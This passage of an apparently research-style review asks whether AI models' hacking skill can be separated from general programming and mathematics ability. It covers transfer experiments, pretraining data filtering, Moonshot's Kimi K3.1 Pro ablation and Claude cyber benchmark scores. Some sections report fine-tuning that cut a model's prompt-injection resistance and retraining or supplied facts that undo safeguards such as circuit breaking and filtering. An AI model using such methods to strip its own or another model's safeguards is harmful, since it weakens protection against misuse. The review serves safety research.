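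These tests also allow a rough check on how much of the improvement needed security training. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer general model of about the same size, averaged 77.3. That is 5.3 points above the baseline, Qwen3-8B, while XekRung, the model with cyber training, gained 9.0 points, so the retained share is 58%. This comparison is far from an ablation, because Qwen3.5 and XekRung differ in much more than security training, and Qwen3.5 may have had some of that too. The figure also covers only knowledge, since all 15 tests are written questions. XekRung's training included hacking puzzles and simulated attacks, but Alibaba has left tests of practical hacking for a later, larger model.

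Cyber training can change a model's willingness as well as its skill. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 security instructions and answers that deliberately included some malicious material. The models scored up to 92.5% on a security quiz, but all seven became less resistant to every kind of adversarial attack in the study. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which text is planted to override a model's instructions, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

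These scores measure how well safeguards hold up under manipulation rather than how often a model refuses, though a model with weaker safeguards probably refuses less. This makes transfer harder to measure, because a model that declines fewer tasks will score higher on a hacking test even if it has learned nothing new.

### Practice at repairing software

Few experiments measure how much hacking skill programming practice produces by itself. This matters more than transfer in the other direction, because a developer who leaves hacking exercises out of training still has to include programming. The most direct evidence is a side result in Cyber-Zero.

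Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to fix bugs in real software projects. Without any hacking practice, the 32B version solved 12.7% of the puzzles, against 23.2% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The 7B version solved none, against 10.8% for its ordinary counterpart. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging and code completion skills do not transfer to cybersecurity. If that were generally true, it would strongly support the idea that offensive cyber skill can be separated from general problem-solving skill in training.

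Their other results suggest a different explanation. They found that the 7B repair model was failing to follow basic instructions, apparently because it had adapted too closely to the format of repair tasks. They then gave all the models the same hacking practice. The 7B repair model rose from 0 to 16.7%, and the ordinary 7B model reached 16.8%. At 32B, the repair model reached 26.3% and the ordinary one 27.9%. Repair practice had apparently hidden the models' hacking skill rather than removed it. It hadn't added any either, since the repair models should then have finished ahead.

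The strength of this evidence depends on which ordinary model served as the baseline, and two papers label it differently. Cyber-Zero calls it Qwen2.5-Instruct, while CTF-Dojo attributes the same scores to Qwen2.5-Coder. The repair models started from Qwen2.5-Coder. If the baseline was also Qwen2.5-Coder, the comparison is close to a true ablation, with repair practice as the only difference. If it was Qwen2.5-Instruct, the models also differed in how much programming they had learned beforehand.

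*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026), co-written by the lead researcher on both projects, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities resembles software development, at which models are already strong. It also argues that many attacks depend on reasoning about a system from first principles rather than on memorised exploits, so removing exploits from the training data would leave the main source of risk in place.

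This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the scores in the same paper only partly support it. The best systems at the time solved 78.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, but only 28.9% of CyberGym and 12.5% of a test of exploiting flaws in web applications. Their skill at fixing bugs hadn't made them equally good at attack. Top models have since scored close to the maximum on CyberGym, but they may have trained on similar tasks.

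### When practice transfers between subjects

Research on other subjects helps explain why repair practice transferred so badly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those good at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other subjects. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked examples often lost general ability.

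The repair models learned by imitation, so their poor results on hacking puzzles fit this pattern. Leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning for programming, and this training would probably transfer to hacking better than SWE-agent-LM's imitation training did. That inference is based on results in mathematics, since nobody in these studies trained a model on software repair by reinforcement learning and then tested how well it could exploit software.

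Transfer also seems to depend on what was in a model's pretraining text. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on six kinds of task in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved easily when the model was trained on other kinds of task. Performance on the rarer kinds, which were logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, improved meaningfully only when the model was trained on them directly.

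Hacking is probably one of the familiar subjects, because contestants publish thousands of solutions and security researchers write at length about real flaws. If so, a model could get better at hacking by practicing only programming and mathematics. The same finding gives some reason to hope that a model that had read very little about hacking would need direct practice to become good at it. In that case, filtering the pretraining text and leaving out hacking exercises would work better together than either would alone, although the study did not test this.

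### Mathematics and the breaking of ciphers

Cryptography overlaps most with general skill, because breaking a cipher can be a purely mathematical problem. One puzzle in the Cyber-Zero training data hides a message behind an unfamiliar set of arithmetic rules. The solver has to notice that the rules are ordinary multiplication in a well-known number system, and a standard mathematics package can then do the rest. A good algebra student with no background in security could solve it.

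In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) wrote a program that generates cryptography puzzles like those in hacking contests, based on 50 kinds of cipher or protocol. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, which could write and run Python code, on the easy puzzles for about 250 steps on a single graphics processor. On easy puzzles it had not seen before, the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%. It also did better on picoCTF, a set of 120 puzzles that includes web, forensics and other categories, and on a 135-question cryptography quiz.

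Much of what the model learned was more elementary than hacking skill. Before training, it often wrote a sensible program and then made up an answer instead of running it. The reward gave up to 1.0 for the right answer and up to 0.8 for good habits, such as producing code that ran without errors. The share of programs that ran rose from 39% to 56%, mostly within the first 30 steps, and the share of answers in the right format doubled to nearly 80% within 50 steps. Correct solutions rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. A model that has learned to run its code and wait for the result will do better at almost any task that involves code, so the gains outside cryptography are weak evidence that hacking skill, such as knowledge of ciphers, transfers from one category to another.

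The scores of models without this training are more informative. Muzsai and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, a model built for long chains of reasoning, 50 puzzles of mixed difficulty. It solved 32% of them at least once in eight attempts without Python and 92% with it. Python raised the score of GPT-4.1, which isn't built for long reasoning, from 26% to 34%, and that of the untrained Llama-3.1-8B from 2% to 10%. A strong general reasoner with a programming tool could therefore solve almost all of these puzzles at least once, even though OpenAI's content moderation interrupted some of its attempts. However, it solved only 38% of the puzzles in a majority of its attempts. OpenAI may also have trained o3 on similar puzzles, so the result can't be credited to mathematical ability alone.

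Unlike contest puzzles, which have planted weaknesses, the cryptography that protects the internet has survived decades of expert scrutiny. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of that cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

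The skills are much harder to separate here than in the puzzles. A developer might be able to withhold practice at exploiting browsers without much harm to a model's programming, but it's hard to see how anyone could train a model to do research-level mathematics while keeping it from noticing that a cipher is weak. Outsiders don't know the methods, so they can't tell how much the models relied on specialist knowledge of cryptography. But that knowledge is largely mathematics, and it appears in the same textbooks and journals as material that developers would want a model to learn.

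Mathematical ability can supply one very powerful part of an offensive skill, but perhaps only rarely the whole of it. Exploiting a weakness found in an algorithm on paper may take more computing time than anyone has. An attacker who can exploit it still has to find a system that uses the algorithm in the vulnerable way, get the right data, and do something useful with the result. Mathematics also contributes little to most of the steps that the cyber ranges test.

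### What carries over and what has to be learned

Another comparison in Cyber-Zero gives the best clue to what hacking practice teaches. Zhuo and colleagues made a second training set from contestants' solutions, this time with one model writing each trajectory in a single pass. The resulting attempts were short and had few errors. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them cut its score on the school puzzles from 41.8% to 25.3% and raised the share of attempts in which it got stuck repeating the same action from 36.0% to 73.5%. For the normal training set, the model imitating the contestant was prompted to make mistakes and correct them. Fine-tuning on that set instead raised the score to 64.8% and cut the share of stuck attempts to 11.1%.

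Both training sets were about hacking, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. Seeing attempts fail and then seeing how to recover helped. Trying something else when an idea fails is a useful kind of persistence, and it is as much a part of debugging or laboratory work as of hacking. Reading unfamiliar code and testing a guess about what it does are probably shared too, but no experiment here isolates those two abilities, so this inference rests mainly on how similar the tasks look. Shared abilities may not always carry over, since the repair models had also practised on multi-step tasks and still did badly when the format changed.

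Knowledge of particular systems, security tools and exploit techniques seems more specific to hacking. Zhuo and colleagues had six models attempt the 658 CTF-Dojo puzzles without further training, and all six did far worse at binary exploitation than at cryptography. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 41.2% of the cryptography puzzles and 14.7% of the exploitation ones, and Qwen3-32B solved 21.9% and 1.8%. Cryptography uses mathematics that a model learns for other reasons, while exploitation depends on specialised knowledge of memory and defences. However, the exploitation puzzles may also have been harder.

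The six models then tried again with a contestant's published solution as a hint, wherever one was available, with the answer removed. Solutions existed for only 150 of the puzzles, but the average number solved rose from 168 to 217. This shows that a written explanation can make up for some of what the models lacked without any change to their weights. It can't show exactly what they lacked, because a solution to the same puzzle gives away much of the reasoning as well as the technique.

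If this division is roughly right, leaving hacking practice out of training mainly removes the specific part of the skill, and any model that programs well will still have the general part. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the specific part is to acquire another way. The small models gained some of it from 486 examples, or from a solution they could read. A stronger model might work out more of it unaided from the code it is given, and the protection would then shrink as general skill improved.

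## Filtering dangerous text out of pretraining data

Models learn the specialised part of hacking, such as how a browser's defences work and how attackers have got past them, mostly from text. A developer could remove that text from the pretraining data. This has worked fairly well in experiments with biology, weapons and medicine. It is probably harder for hacking, because much of the text that teaches hacking also teaches programming.

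### How a filter works

A developer starts by defining the unwanted subject, usually with examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected as close to that subject, and 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep. The papers in the unwanted set are stand-ins for dangerous text and are fairly harmless themselves.

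The next step is a screen that takes little compute, because the pretraining set had about 410 million documents, too many for a large model to read. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the unwanted papers, then searched every document for them. About 92% of the documents passed this screen and went into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be unwanted. Its training examples included papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because the same facts can appear on the web in any of these forms.

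The developer then chooses a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed about 1% of the pretraining documents and 2% of the mid-training ones. With a threshold of 0.0105, it removed about 5% of the mid-training documents, including any that the classifier gave at least a 2% chance of being unwanted.

Finally, the developer replaces the missing text and trains the model. Otherwise, a lower score might only mean that the model was trained on less text. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues used replacement documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The bigger drawback is that filtering only works before training, so a developer who later finds that the filter missed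 something has to train again or accept the flaw.

It is also hard to tell in advance whether a classifier is good enough. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study for Anthropic, compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best method on artificial test documents was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet flag text that matched a written description of harmful content. This was too expensive to run on all the data, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after a much smaller classifier. The model they trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better than combining the two. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages were too different from the artificial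 test documents.

### What a filter loses and what it misses

Suppose a developer has a million technical documents, and 10,000 of them teach hacking. A word list flags 9,800 of these, along with 90,000 useful documents that happen to mention overflows, payloads or privileges. The developer can delete everything on the flagged pile or have a classifier check it first. With invented but plausible numbers, the choice looks like this:

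| Filter | Hacking documents left in | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 200 | 90,000 |
| Word list, then classifier with a low threshold | 400 | 18,000 |
| Word list, then classifier with a high threshold | 2,200 | 2,700 |

The word list in this example catches 98% of the hacking documents, the same share that O'Brien and colleagues measured for theirs. But only a tenth of the documents it flags are about hacking, while about half of those their list flagged in tests were unwanted. This is because unwanted documents made up over a third of their test sets but make up only 1% of this example. They would also be rare in a real training set, so false alarms would be a bigger problem there than the tests suggest.

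The low threshold removes 18,000 of the 990,000 useful documents, or less than 2%, but the losses wouldn't be spread evenly across topics. If 30,000 of the useful documents are about memory errors and how to fix them, and 15,000 of the removed documents come from that group, the model misses half of what it would have read about a very common kind of bug.

The same threshold misses 4% of the hacking documents. Suppose 50 documents explain a technique, and the filter misses each independently at that rate. On average two explanations survive, and the chance that none do is 0.96^50, or 13%. Most techniques would therefore still be explained somewhere in the training set.

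Two explanations may be too few for a model to learn from, but it can learn a surprising amount from a little text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that was trained on English pages and picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

### Scores after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They tested the models' knowledge of dangerous biology with four-option questions in two formats. In one, the model saw all the options together. In the other, it rated each option without seeing the rest, which makes it harder to guess from clues. Random guessing would score 25% in both.

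| Filter | Dangerous biology, options together (%) | Dangerous biology, options apart (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with classifier added in mid-training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

When the answer options were shown separately, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. When the options were shown together, the model with the strictest filter scored 35.4%, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing, so it kept 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at taking tests. On the original version of the questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer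 from the options alone, but this may not have removed every clue.

Filtering did little harm to general skill. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the model with the strictest filter scored 43.2%, and the version with a classifier in mid-training scored 44.8%. The apparent improvement with a classifier comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering makes models better.

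Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Filtering lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would again score 25%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above guessing, which left two thirds of the measurable knowledge in place. They found no significant drop in prose, code or general knowledge, but the mathematics results were noisy. Text about nerve agents has very little to do with code, so the code result is weak evidence that filtering out offensive cyber text would preserve programming skill.

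### Filtering words instead of documents

A useful document may contain only one dangerous paragraph, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They tried two methods, masking and removal. With masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them.

The experiments used medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the neighbouring one to protect, because training models large enough to show real dangerous abilities was too expensive. For the same loss of medical skill, filtering individual tokens harmed biology skill less than filtering whole documents. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

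Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text out of pretraining data had a larger effect on larger models. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 as much compute if the filter removed individual tokens, and about 1/30 as much if it removed whole documents.

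If that trend continued, filtering would work best on the very large models that developers worry about most. But this means extrapolating from 1.8 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and the trend is in how well models predict text, which the filter directly interferes with. Larger models may also be better at working out what they haven't read, although results on medical exams show little sign of this.

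### Retraining a filtered model or giving it the facts

Filtering is most attractive for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the unwanted papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

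Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage for token removal. With token removal, their 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as much text to recover its medical skill as a model that had gone through unlearning. With document filtering, it needed only 1.5 times as much. They also found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining compute.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a doubt about why the Deep Ignorance models were hard to retrain. Two sets of weights can produce identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in an equivalent form made that model slower to retrain than a filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous text. Slow retraining therefore does not prove that the missing text is the only obstacle. *DETER*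 (2026) tests the related idea of using the unwanted text during pretraining to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps take little computing. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, so they expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Good training data for hacking is much easier to get, because contestants publish their solutions for free.

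Supplying the missing facts was even easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models then did well, because they could still read and use facts they lacked. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

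### Why code is a harder case than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small number of documents. For example, a model can't easily deduce which laboratory method works on a given virus if that information wasn't in its training data. Hacking also involves such facts, like which defences a particular browser version has. But knowledge of how programs use memory is enough for a model to find a missing length check. That knowledge comes from programming textbooks and compiler manuals, which no developer of a coding model would remove.

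*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* points out that even when complete filtering makes the weights independent of the removed documents, the safe documents can still support the harmful task.

A model used for hacking also works in conditions much like the open-book test. It often has the target's code, and it may have manuals or a web connection. It can try an idea on a copy of the program and see within seconds whether it works, whereas a biologist might wait weeks. Missing knowledge should therefore matter less in hacking than in biology, at least for a model that is good at experimenting.

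Defining the unwanted text is also difficult. *RedSage* (2026) describes the opposite project, adding cybersecurity text to a model's training. The developers picked security pages out of a large web collection, which shows that text on the subject can be found. But their hand-picked sources include Linux manuals and command-line cheat sheets as well as hacking tutorials and sample payloads, so a filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would also remove the manuals.

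Token filtering would help with a bug report that ends with a working exploit. It would help less with a security patch, because programmers can learn what to fix and attackers can learn where the flaw was from the same few lines. Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the surrounding words to decide whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program, but context can't be used to classify a patch as being for defenders or attackers, since it is useful to both.

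In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues gave their classifier documents on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep, so the paper's good general scores don't show how much general skill a model would lose if that text were removed. A filter poorly matched to technical material can remove most of it. Reflection, a company that develops open models, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that standard quality filters for web pages would have removed 80 to 88% of the text from the mathematics, code and science pages it used. Those filters are designed to remove poor writing rather than dangerous text, so a cyber filter need not remove nearly as much, but its developer would have to check its effect on code separately.

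### The case for filtering cyber text anyway

Ordinary programmers have little use for some hacking text. To write secure code, they need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them. They rarely need to know how attackers defeat the random placement of a program's parts in memory, because the compiler and operating system provide that defence automatically. They also don't need malware source code or collections of working exploits for old flaws. A classifier could probably recognise much of this text, which mostly concerns exploitation, the part of hacking that differs most from programming.

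A partial loss of knowledge could also make a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and missing knowledge lowers the chance of getting each one right from 98% to 90%. The chance of completing all 20 falls from 67% to 12%. This overstates the benefit of filtering, since a real attacker can retry a failed step, but retries take time and give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

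The main worry about removing this text is that a model that knows less about attacks will write less secure code without its users realising. A developer could test this by comparing the code that filtered and unfiltered models write. Developers might also be able to train the model to admit what it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline medical questions. The model trained with token removal declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

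Filtering takes little compute compared with training, so even a modest reduction in offensive skill might justify it. People who need the removed knowledge for defensive work could use a separate model with tighter access. The case for filtering is much weaker if it also damages debugging skill, so it needs to be tested on cyber text rather than on biology again.

### Beam and the missing comparison

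Reflection removed cyber text from the training data of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model whose weights it released in November 2026. Code made up 35% of the pretraining tokens. Reflection says it kept out collections of exploits, malware source code and operational tradecraft, and that it also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests.

It then ran Beam on 50 private capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular. Forty tested single skills and ten came from CyScenarioBench, the set of long simulated operations. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy tasks and about half of the 21 medium ones. No model in the comparison solved more than six of the 14 hard tasks, and Beam solved the second-highest number. It failed the single expert task. Its total was therefore in the twenties, while the two best models solved 31 each.

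Those scores can't show what the filter did, because Reflection doesn't report results for a Beam trained without it. An unfiltered Beam might have solved 35 tasks, which would mean the filter worked well, or the same number as the filtered one, which would mean it did nothing. Other companies' models differ in too many other ways to stand in for an unfiltered Beam.

Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy tasks, but Beam missed five of them and still did better than most on the hard ones. A filter could cause this by removing routine techniques while leaving general problem-solving intact. So could refusals, or the software that ran the model, which Reflection had not tuned for security work. With only 14 tasks at each of these levels, luck may also have played a part.

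Irregular's evaluation of Beam doesn't resolve this. Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of single-skill tasks, and it completed no CyScenarioBench scenarios. Zero is a common score on that benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the same result for GLM-5.2, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025.

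It is also unclear how thorough the filter was. In its account of pretraining safety, Reflection says it removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and will add filters for individual harms in future. It mentions excluding hacking material only in the section on cyber tests. The exclusion may have applied mainly to later training, or Reflection may have left out certain sources rather than screening every document.

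Training a second Beam just for comparison would be extremely expensive, but Reflection could test a cyber filter on smaller models. It already tests other data changes on a series of models with up to about 6 billion active parameters before using those changes at full scale. Models of that size have little hacking skill, which limits what the test could detect, but they do have some. Qwen3-8B, for instance, could solve some contest puzzles before any extra hacking practice, so a similarly capable model would have some skill that filtering could remove.

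## What happened when developers left cyber tasks out of later training

Moonshot AI has published a comparison of models trained with and without security material in the later stages of training, whereas Reflection has not reported results for a Beam trained without its filter. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot removed security material from the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept the ordinary programming. It then compared the result with a version trained on everything. Anthropic has taken a looser approach and says it did not deliberately train some of its Claude models on cyber tasks. The Moonshot and Anthropic models are strong general models that are still very good at hacking.

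### Two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) summarises what the company reported about hacking. As Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Moonshot traced this to security content mixed into the general mid-training data and to a group of security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That seems generous, since somebody must have chosen the security tasks, although they may have been meant to teach defence.

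Moonshot removed both kinds of material and measured the effect on an internal test of exploitation, the part of hacking that looked most distinct from ordinary programming. The tasks use recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual defences switched on. For each task, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run code the model has chosen.

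The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, a figure that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also uses for comparison. This gives a retained share of:

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 = 83%

About five sixths of the improvement over K3 therefore came from training that Moonshot did not count as security training. That training raised the share of tasks solved from a third to four fifths. If exploitation were a separate skill that models learn mainly from hacking material, the released model should have stayed much closer to K3.

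### The choice of scale

The removal looks more effective if we count failures, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Both success rates are close to 100%, which probably makes the share of cyber skill the model retained look larger than it is.

One way to correct for this is to estimate how often each model would succeed in a single attempt. Suppose the attempts are independent and the tasks are equally hard. A model with a chance p of succeeding in one attempt then solves this share of tasks in three:

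share solved = 1 − (1 − p)³

Calculating p from the published scores gives 12.6% for K3, 54.4% for the version with the security material and 42.5% for the released model. The gain over K3 is therefore 41.8 percentage points with the security material and 29.9 points for the released model, so the retained share is 29.9 / 41.8, or 72%.

Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds instead, which stretches both ends of a percentage scale. If s is the share of tasks solved, the log odds are ln(s / (1 − s)). They are −0.69 for K3, 2.25 for the version with the material and 1.45 for the released model, which gives a retained share of 73%.

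Between 70 and 85% of the gain remained without the security material, depending on the scale. If exploitation skill grew steadily between the releases of K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October, removing that material set the model back two to four weeks.

### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

The test may be very small. The three percentages match scores of 7, 19 and 17 out of 21 tasks. If each score is simply the share of tasks solved, the test had 21, 42, 63 or 84 tasks, or at least 100.

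If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer of them with the security material removed. Two equally skilled models that each solve six tasks in seven on average would show a gap at least that large, in that direction, about a quarter of the time. The retained share would have been 67% if the released model had solved 15 tasks and 100% if it had solved 19. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too big to be luck, so the evidence that general training improved exploitation is much stronger than any estimate of the effect of removing the security material.

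Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't check how hard it is. It is probably easier than ExploitBench, where AISI and CAISI found that K3 never took full control of a target. A score of 81% on Moonshot's test doesn't mean the released model has nearly mastered exploitation.

The two versions may also differ in more than the security material. Maier describes the comparison model as a checkpoint, which is a saved state of a model during training, so it may have had more or less training overall than the released model. And because Moonshot removed material from two stages at once, its result can't show which stage mattered. This matters to developers because searching a huge mid-training collection for security content is harder than dropping a few reinforcement learning tasks.

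Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which had itself learned from security data. The released model inherited that knowledge, so Moonshot's removal of cyber tasks from later training provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer left out security material from the beginning. Leaving it out from the beginning might reduce cyber skill much more.

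The result also depends on what Moonshot counted as security material. It kept general coding tasks, which could easily include repairing memory errors. Training on such repairs teaches a model much of what it needs to find and trigger a flaw. A stricter definition would presumably lower the exploit score further but also remove more of the training that makes the model useful to programmers.

### General skill and outside tests

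The released model doesn't appear to have lost much general skill. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic command-line work, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 and K3 scored 55.95. Maier notes that Moonshot chose the test conditions, ran Kimi mostly inside Anthropic's Claude Code software, and took some competitors' scores from other companies' publications.

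Maier reports no programming score for the version that kept the security material. That version might have scored 66% on Terminal-Bench or 72%. The ablation therefore measures how far the cyber score fell but not how the removal affected general skill, and showing that the two skills can be separated requires both.

Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and outsiders have begun to test them. In BB Arena, an independent test, models attack 100 private practice websites and web services without source code or hints. A model has to prove four successive steps before a target counts as solved. K3.1 Pro solved 12 of the 100, as did GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21.

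Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro outscores a version of the DeepSeek model on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If hacking scores depended only on general ability, K3.1 Pro should have done better. We would expect its low score if leaving cyber tasks out of later training had hurt its hacking more than its other skills.

But it is weak evidence. BB Arena lists neither K3 nor the version with the security material, so K3.1 Pro may have inherited K3's weakness at hacking. DeepSeek may have trained its model on web security. The test also covers a different kind of hacking from Moonshot's, because the model can't see the source code and has to work out how a site behaves by probing it. Some models may also have declined tasks they could have done.

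Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending the frontier of cyber skill with openly published weights, rather than to produce a model that can't hack. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. A small reduction in cyber skill can meet that aim if other companies' models are already better, but it would not satisfy a developer who wanted to give a model to anyone without worrying about how they used it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the curbs amid growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

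### Claude models without deliberate cyber training

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and so attributes any cyber skill the model has to general improvements. SecurityWeek reports that the company presents the model's weakness at exploitation as a deliberate outcome. Anthropic also did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5, from its cheaper Sonnet line, for cyber, and found it much weaker than Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time.

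Anthropic had actively tried to reduce cyber skill when training the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, but the model was not especially bad at hacking compared with other Claude models. Sonnet 5 was weaker than Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks, even though Anthropic describes no comparable effort to reduce Sonnet 5's cyber skill. Opus models are larger, which may fully explain the difference.

Declining to train a model on hacking is a weaker measure than Moonshot's, which was to find and remove the security content scattered through its general-purpose data. Opus 5 could have learned from a lot of similar content even if Anthropic never gave it a cyber task. Anthropic says it used filtering and classification to clean its training data, but it doesn't say that it removed security content.

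Opus 5 was much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The table compares both with Mythos 5. The last column shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
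| ExploitBench, average milestones out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The ExploitBench averages come from the runs with encouragement to keep trying. The full-exploit counts are totals over 410 runs, with and without that encouragement.

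The comparison between the two Opus models gives more reason to doubt that the skills can be separated. Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox 147, and Opus 5 produced 131. On ExploitBench the number rose from 2 to 99. If Anthropic is right about where Opus 5's cyber skill came from, ordinary improvements in a general model were enough to produce these gains.

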